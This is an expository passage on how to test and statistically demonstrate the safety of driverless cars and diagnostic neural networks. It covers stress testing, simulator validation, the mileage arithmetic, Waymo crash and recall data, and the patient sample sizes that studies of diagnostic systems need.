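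Kim and colleagues defend the general idea of coverage. They argue that researchers have judged it mostly by adversarial examples, which are a narrow kind of fault, and that a test set can cover a lot of ordinary behaviour without provoking many failures. They recommend judging coverage measures on networks with deliberately planted mistakes, such as errors in the training code. For now, a high coverage figure is weak evidence that a car or diagnostic product is safe.

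### From a driving domain to a list of tests

To test a whole car, engineers usually divide the operational design domain into scenarios taken from traffic rules, crash records and recorded drives. They first describe each scenario in a sentence, such as "another car cuts in on a motorway". They then choose its parameters and their ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 50 m and a closing speed of 0 to 15 m/s. Finally, they pick exact values and run the test. The German research project PEGASUS called the scenarios at these three stages functional, logical and concrete.

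Engineers can store a library of scenarios and repeat every old test after each software change. Waymo's cars began to leave stopped school buses too early after an update to the software that predicts other road users' movements. A school bus scenario in the library would have caught this fault only if the simulated car had to wait long enough for the fault to appear.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with four values each, such as weather, lighting, road type, a pedestrian's behaviour and what hides the pedestrian, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from different factors occurs together in some test, and 16 well-chosen tests are enough. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most faults in conventional software depend on only a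 few factors, which is the usual argument for the method.

It's unclear whether the same is true of neural networks. The 16 tests contain every pair but only a quarter of the possible triples, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when a child is behind a parked van at dusk.

### Searching for a crash

A program can use the result of each test run to choose the next one, instead of following a list fixed in advance. Suppose a car cuts in and then holds its speed, while the car behind it takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the rear car needs 13.3 m to avoid a crash. A gap of 20 m leaves 6.7 m to spare, and a gap of 15 m leaves 1.7 m. Both runs pass, so recording only crashes would not distinguish them. A search program that records the margin can use the decrease to choose a smaller gap, such as 12 m, and find the crash.

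*Adaptive stress testing* extends this to a whole sequence of events. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, and in 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At every time step, a learning algorithm chooses how the pedestrians move and how much noise to add to the car's measurements. It receives a penalty for each unlikely choice and a very large penalty if the run ends without a crash, so it searches for the most probable way for the car to crash. For example, a crash caused by one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would receive a smaller penalty than a crash caused by four independent disturbances of 1 in 10 each, which together have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

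Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They changed the reward to favour runs that differ from earlier ones and runs in which the car itself breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model behind the following-distance formula in the section on driving.

In 2018 Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues compared a guided method with random sampling on a simulated motorway, where the other cars behaved according to models built from recorded traffic. Their method starts with random runs, picks out those that came closest to a crash and draws later runs from similar conditions. It evaluated the driving system 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling. The speedup depends on the system and scenario, and it does not make up for a poor simulator, which can produce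 crashes that would not happen on real roads.

### When to believe a simulator

A simulator must be accurate in the respects that affect a test's outcome. If it assumes braking at 8 m/s² when the wet road allows only 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 m in simulation but needs 40 m on the road. A test with an obstacle 30 m away would then pass in simulation, although the real car would crash. More realistic graphics would not correct this error, but images matter a great deal when testing pedestrian detection. Ghalan and colleagues found with fog that two images that look alike to a person can affect a network very differently. A metamorphic test with inaccurate fog can therefore report failures that would not occur on a road, or miss ones that would.

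UN guidelines on automated driving list five things to examine about a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. For the central check, engineers repeat some runs on a track, record the positions and speeds of everyone involved, recreate each run in the simulator, and compare the braking, the distances and the moment at which the car detects each object. They need to use runs that they did not use to tune the simulator, just as they should not test a network on its training images.

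In 2020 Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues compared simulated tests with runs of a real automated car at a Californian test track. They searched for cases in simulation, then staged some safe and some unsafe ones on the track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. These percentages are rough because there were few track runs. The false alarms took up track time, but the cases that passed in simulation and were unsafe on the track are the greater concern, because an engineer who trusted the simulator would never have staged them.

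### Stress tests for diagnosis

Testers can often check a diagnostic network against stored scans with known diagnoses. But a single average over all the scans can hide a group of patients for whom the network works badly, a problem called *hidden stratification*. In 2020 the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from a large public collection. Its overall area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen scan with pneumothorax had an 87% chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it.

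Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and most of the patients with the disease in this collection already had one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. So the network ranked an untreated patient below a healthy one 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a treated patient. Untreated patients most need the diagnosis, but a network that partly detects drains helps them least.

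The collection had no labels for drains, so no automatic breakdown of the results by label would have revealed the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Doctors can list the important subtypes in advance and label them, which is thorough but slow. They can look for a pattern in the network's errors, which depends on somebody noticing it. Or a program can cluster similar scans and compare the error rates, which needs no extra labels but finds only groups whose scans differ in ways the program can detect.

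A drain is an example of a *shortcut*, a feature that goes along with the disease in the data but isn't a sign of it. Testers can sometimes add or remove such a feature to see whether the network's output changes. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. On the unmarked pictures, a commercially available network had a specificity of 84.1%. With ink beside the same moles, specificity fell to 45.8%, so the number of harmless moles that it called melanoma rose from 17 to 58 out of 107. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity was 97.2%. This was in effect a metamorphic test, and it is convincing because the moles themselves had not changed.

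A network can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that 34% of the chest X-rays from one New York hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A rule based only on where an X-ray came from would have had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. Testers can check for this shortcut by measuring accuracy separately within each hospital and for each scanner, where the image's origin doesn't help predict the diagnosis, but this doesn't replace a study at a new hospital.

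Testers need to test networks on poor images separately, because researchers often remove these images from stored collections. In the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues visited, the eye-screening system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. A test on good images doesn't measure how well a screening programme serves patients with poor ones. If a network finds 90% of cases in readable images, but one patient in five has an unreadable image and nobody follows these patients up, the programme finds only 72% of all cases.

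Dividing the data this way soon leaves too few patients in each group for a reliable test. A set of 10,000 screening scans in which 1% show cancer contains 100 cancers. Five age groups and four scanner models make 20 combinations, with an average of five cancers in each. Even if the network flags all five cancers in one combination, its true sensitivity there could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. Testers therefore have to choose the groups that matter most and collect extra cases for them.

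### Failures, frequencies and proofs

Tests that look for failures don't show how common the failures are. DeepXplore produced 1,720 disagreements between steering networks from 2,000 road images, but it kept altering each image to make the networks disagree, so 86% isn't the share of real scenes in which a network is wrong. To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to sample cases as often as they occur in real use, or correct for the difference, as O'Kelly and colleagues do. If their method tries sudden braking 50 times as often as real drivers do it, each resulting crash counts as one fiftieth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the traffic model captures how often real drivers brake suddenly.

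Random sampling usually misses rare faults, so developers also need to search for failures, and they need to keep the cases from the two methods separate. Once engineers have retrained a network on the failures that a search found, its success on them shows that those failures were fixed but is little evidence that others of the same kind were.

If a requirement covers every input in a set, a single valid counterexample proves that the network violates it, as the input (100, 0) did for the small network in the first section. To be valid, the counterexample has to be a case that the requirement covers. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian who accelerates faster than any human can, the crash shows that the simulator's settings are unrealistic, but not that the network violates the requirement.

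A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, however long it runs. Its result deserves more confidence if the search is good at finding faults that are known to exist. Testers can check this by planting faults and seeing whether the search finds them. SoundnessBench applies this method to verifiers.

Testing amounts to proof if the tester can try every case. VeriVis, a tool described by Pei, Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that pixels take only whole-number values. Brightening or darkening a scan by up to 20 steps gives 41 different images, counting the original. Running the network on all 41 proves whether its answer stays the same. An image also has a finite, though sometimes very large, number of different rotations. But if every pixel of a 28 by 28 image can independently stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images,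 and only a verifier that handles whole sets of inputs at once can cover them.

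## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe?

Testing on public roads exposes a car to real traffic, so the results don't depend on how realistically a simulator models fog or pedestrians. But serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet can drive for years without having enough of them to estimate their rate.

### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn reaches 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A car with a fatal crash rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without one. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate.

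*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the US, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even with no deaths, the test would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average human driver.

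### Measuring an improvement

It takes far more driving to show that a car is somewhat better than human drivers. Let H be the human death rate per mile, and suppose the cars' true rate is 20% lower. Over n miles, human drivers would cause Hn deaths on average and the cars 0.8Hn. The cars' actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. For the gap of 0.2Hn to stand out at the usual 95% level, it has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

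0.2Hn ≥ 1.645·√(0.8Hn)

This gives Hn = 54, the number of deaths human drivers would cause over about 5 billion miles. The cars would cause about 43. Even then, the improvement would go undetected half the time because of chance. To detect it 80% of the time, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% better, they would need 215 billion miles, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

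Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and for crashes of any kind, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
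| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's crash-data web page, *Safety Impact*. At that pace, about 100 million miles in half a year, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take 55 years.

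### A million years of testing

In the early 1990s, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a more general argument about software on which lives depend, such as flight control. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

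Testing can still take far too long when engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

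Another idea is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. This gives very low failure rates if the programs fail independently. But Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

Their argument is weaker for cars than for airliners if the cars only have to match human drivers. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, just outside the range they call "ultrareliability". They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas Waymo has more than 3,800 cars. Their argument applies in full to a car meant to be 100 times safer than a human driver, because testing would have to cover 27.5 billion miles even if nobody died.

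Even a company with a large fleet must drive its cars hundreds of millions of miles on public roads before it can show that they are safe enough to be driven there.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) calls this difficulty the "approval trap" and describes how BMW avoided it for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW estimated how often individual components fail and used those estimates to calculate the risk for the whole car. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the car fails to brake in about one encounter in 90,000. Testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times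 as many as the 1,000 encounters used to test the sensors.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, as does Mobileye's estimate for redundant sensors in the section on driving. If something defeats all three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails ten times as often as calculated, but a test of 1,000 encounters would include no such failure about 90% of the time. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in this first example, and their framework includes a separate analysis of failures that occur together.

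### Starting with some confidence

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers already have evidence from simulation, track tests and design reviews. Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to take this evidence into account. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as the miles accumulate. When there are few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who has to assign a probability to every possible rate will end up inventing some of the probabilities.

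In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an engineer states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just deadlier than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one.

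The odds that the car is acceptable are then 9 to 1 before it drives, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the very safe car has a 99% chance of a clean record, compared with 47% for the car at the human rate. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or 2.1, which raises them to 19 to 1. So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But if the engineer starts out only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles.

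The saving in miles depends entirely on the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, if the backup is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The proofs about following distance described earlier could also support it. But such evidence probably doesn't justify 90% confidence in the whole car, because a proof that starts from measured distances doesn't cover a pedestrian the sensors never detect.

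The advantage also disappears after one death. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles with one death on record, the company would need 3.88 billion miles under the conservative method, even with the 90% prior. A standard Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles.

### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Companies update their software every few weeks or months, and each update may introduce new faults. Discarding all the old miles would force a company to start again after every release, but counting them all could let it release a dangerous version because earlier versions had a good record.

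Zhao and colleagues calculate an intermediate answer. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because the calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than a human, while the calculation for the new version starts from only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

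A change of season or city raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces a summer with fewer difficult situations. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. They assume the software stays the same and leave the case where both software and conditions change for future work.

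### Counting smaller crashes

Another way to reduce the distance required is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes may be the better measure, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars drive in the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often in each.

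Judging safety by crash rates requires that driverless crashes be no more deadly than human ones. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was twice as likely to kill, they would look much safer without saving any lives. Serious injuries are a reasonable compromise, because they are more common than deaths and more closely related to deaths than minor crashes are.

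### Rare events in simulation

Simulated miles cost much less than real ones, but estimating the rate of a rare event by random sampling takes many of them. If one run in a million ends in a crash, a tester needs about 100 million runs to estimate that rate to within 10%.

Testers can make dangerous conditions more common in simulation and give each resulting crash less weight. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a crash happens only when the car in front brakes very hard. This occurs in one run out of 10,000, and one in ten of those runs ends in a crash. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000, so a tester would need a million random runs to see ten crashes. A simulator that makes the front car brake hard in half of all runs produces ten crashes in 200 runs. Hard braking is now 5,000 times as common, so each crash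 counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, and ten of them in 200 runs again give a rate of one in 100,000.

In this example the tester already knows which condition is dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses an algorithm to find such conditions, but the estimate still depends on the traffic model. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as drivers in the model do, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct the error.

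Researchers therefore try to match simulated traffic to crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulator that adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. The method assumes that crashes rise in proportion to mistakes, which holds only for small adjustments, so it works in small steps. In *Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues used this approach to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only six of the 14 driving skills they tested.

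That verdict would hold even if the simulator's estimate were ten times too high, because the system would still crash 100 times as often as people do. But nobody could use a simulator with an error that large to show that a good system is 20% safer than human drivers. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing methods for generating crashes often misrepresent either the events before impact or the mix of crash types. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises a popular simulated benchmark, the CARLA Leaderboard, for adding up failures without accounting for how often its test cases occur on real roads.

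### 271 million miles

Waymo has now driven enough real miles to compare injuries directly. Its figures through June 2026 count crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

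The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. For three crashes, Waymo's exact method for small counts gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. Even the upper end is about 85% below the human benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta and lists the difference from the human benchmark there as −100%. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city, so the upper limit of 3/n is 0.35 crashes per million miles, above the benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, its cars had driven 67.1 million miles, also without a serious-injury crash, so the upper limit is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15.

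Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few to compare deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% threshold. Waymo therefore includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not report them separately. It has instead simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that kill people now, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

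### Which human drivers?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there.

The right benchmark for Waymo's crash rate is the national number of crashed vehicles per mile, because when one of Waymo's cars hits another vehicle, only Waymo's car and its miles enter the company's rate. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the number of crashes instead would make Waymo's cars look about 1.8 times as bad as they are.

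People also fail to report many crashes, while US rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. By one federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the benchmark for "any reported injury" from about 2.6 to 3.77, which increases the reduction from 74% to 82%. The correction is a national average, and underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags, so if people fail to report some of those crashes too, its advantage is larger than the table shows.

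A potential weakness of the serious-injury figure is that Waymo confirms each case with a police report and lists it as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so two more among the unknowns would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

The average driver is also a low standard. Goodall (2021) points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that crashes at the average rate is safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Crash reductions of more than 80% could still leave an advantage over these drivers, but the data don't show how large it would be.

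Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Having newer cars doesn't alone explain the difference, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

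Some differences in driving conditions remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages. The cities where it operates get little snow. Its cars also sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. However, the airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show about the same reduction.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. No crash type was significantly more common,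 but 56.7 million miles was too few to detect a moderate increase in the rare types.

The reduction varies a good deal by crash type. In the figures through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a prediction of 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This doesn't require mileage data, which for Waymo come from the company itself, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer overall.

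Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifier of every crash report it uses, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Separating the results by software version is harder, because the totals combine all the miles since the service began. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group. The 95% reduction is therefore an average over many versions, and is weaker evidence about the safety of the version now on the road.

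### Twelve citations and no crashes

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA traces the school bus fault described in the first section to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October and finished the repair in November. The tens of millions of miles driven before the release could not have revealed the fault, because the earlier software did not behave this way.

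The fault did not show up in the crash figures either. Police issued 12 citations linked to it, but no car hit anyone. Suppose a car passes a school bus illegally once per million miles, and one such pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child. This would add 0.0001 serious crashes per million miles to a rate of about 0.01, an increase of 1%. A fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without such an injury to show by driving alone that these injuries are no more common than this.

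Counting encounters with school buses is far more efficient than counting miles. If a car meets 3,000 stopped buses and obeys the signals every time, the 3/n rule puts its violation rate below one in 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence. The encounters have to be typical, with long waits, traffic behind the bus and children crossing. Engineers can stage some on a track or in simulation before a release.

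The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving. Waymo declined and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

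That may be true. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus had human drivers, according to the NTSB. But a car could easily do better than human drivers and still break the law regularly. The district has documented 19 violations in all, Claims Journal reports, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

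NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry has to determine whether the repair failed or whether the later incidents had other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake in January. The cause matters because a test of the repaired software alone would not have included the assistant.

Two other recalls in 2026 involved conditions that are rare or missing in the crash comparison. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 because the cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

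An average crash rate can show whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would over the same miles. It reflects the work of remote staff as well as the software, and includes the effects of hazards that engineers didn't think to specify. Waymo's record is strong evidence for this comparison on city streets. But an average crash rate can't show that the cars obey a particular rule, because a rare violation barely changes the average and a harmless one doesn't change it at all. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and no number of miles on city streets would have revealed the fault in freeway construction zones.

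## How many patients, and what kind of study, show that a diagnostic system is safe?

Disease is far more common among the patients a diagnostic system examines than fatal crashes are on the road. At a diabetic eye-screening clinic, one patient in ten may have eye damage that needs attention. Researchers can therefore measure a system's sensitivity and specificity with a few thousand patients, though showing that the system improves patients' health can take far more.

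### 174 people with the disease

Suppose researchers expect a network's sensitivity to be about 87% and want to measure it to within 5 percentage points. If Se is the expected sensitivity and L the margin of error, they need

n = 1.96² · Se · (1 − Se) / L²

people with the disease, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Here n is 1.96² × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.05², or 174. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

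Researchers usually don't know in advance who is ill, so they have to examine many more people than the number of cases they need. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out Buderer's formula, which divides that number of cases by the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

| Whose sensitivity the study measures | Prevalence | People to examine for 174 cases |
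|---|---|---|
| All patients at a clinic | 10% | 1,740 |
| All women at breast screening | 0.6% | 29,000 |
| A group that makes up 5% of the clinic's patients | 10% | 34,800 |
| A group that makes up 5% of the women screened | 0.6% | 580,000 |

The 1,740 clinic patients include 1,566 without the disease, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 1.5 points. However, the formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed. For a sensitivity of 90% and the same 5-point margin, it gives 138 cases, whereas *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which gives advice on evaluating a blood test, lists 158.

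These numbers are manageable partly because the requirement is modest. A network with 87% sensitivity misses about 23 of the 174 cases, and a study can easily measure an error that common. To show that the network misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, a hospital would need 3,000 confirmed cancers without a miss, according to the 3/n rule from the previous section. At a prevalence of 0.6%, it would have to screen half a million women to find that many.

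Small groups of patients, like rare crashes, provide few cases for testing a system. Researchers can save time by recruiting people whom doctors have already diagnosed, but these patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. The measured sensitivity may then be higher than the system's sensitivity in the people it will screen.

### Stored images and new hospitals

The quickest kind of study runs a network on stored images with known diagnoses. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 retinal images from Thailand's national screening programme, and a panel of specialists decided the correct grades. For disease that needs a referral, the network had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's own graders. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, but it contained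 only images clear enough to grade, whereas the screening system in the Thai clinics described earlier rejected about a fifth of the images.

Images from a hospital that supplied no training data are a harder test. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on data from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana.

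A further experiment helps to explain the drop. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH ones, and a separate network could identify which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. The researchers built training sets that differed only in the share of pneumonia at each hospital system. When the share was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the original two. When it was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the network did better on new patients from those two, but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

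The Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on data from a single hospital system showed no significant drop in AUC in Indiana, but with 39 cases a moderate drop could easily go undetected. Software also extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and sometimes made mistakes.

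Hospitals can also differ in how their doctors define a disease. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, four standard network designs scored lower on data from a hospital in Hainan than on a public collection from Guangzhou. The Hainan hospital based each diagnosis on laboratory tests for the pathogen as well as X-rays, so stricter labels may explain part of the difference.

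### Nine hundred patients in ten clinics

In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients first and then run the system as clinics would use it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes such a study of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. IDx-DR gives a result without a doctor reading the images.

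Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin, who did not know IDx-DR's results, used the professional pictures to decide who had more than mild disease.

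Complete results were available for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity is 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the specificity is 90.7% after a correction for how the researchers recruited patients.

An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. The trial's result differed partly because the system was scored against better diagnoses. In the earlier study, experts had judged the same images that the system received. In the trial, the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that the system's images didn't show. Sensitivity measured on stored images may therefore look high because the experts and the network both miss disease that those images don't show.

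The researchers had planned for at least 149 people with the disease and 682 without it, which gave them a good chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The trial had to show both, a requirement that *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes as standard for such trials. Otherwise a network could succeed by flagging everyone. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that IDx-DR exceeded a target of 85% sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true value could be below the target.

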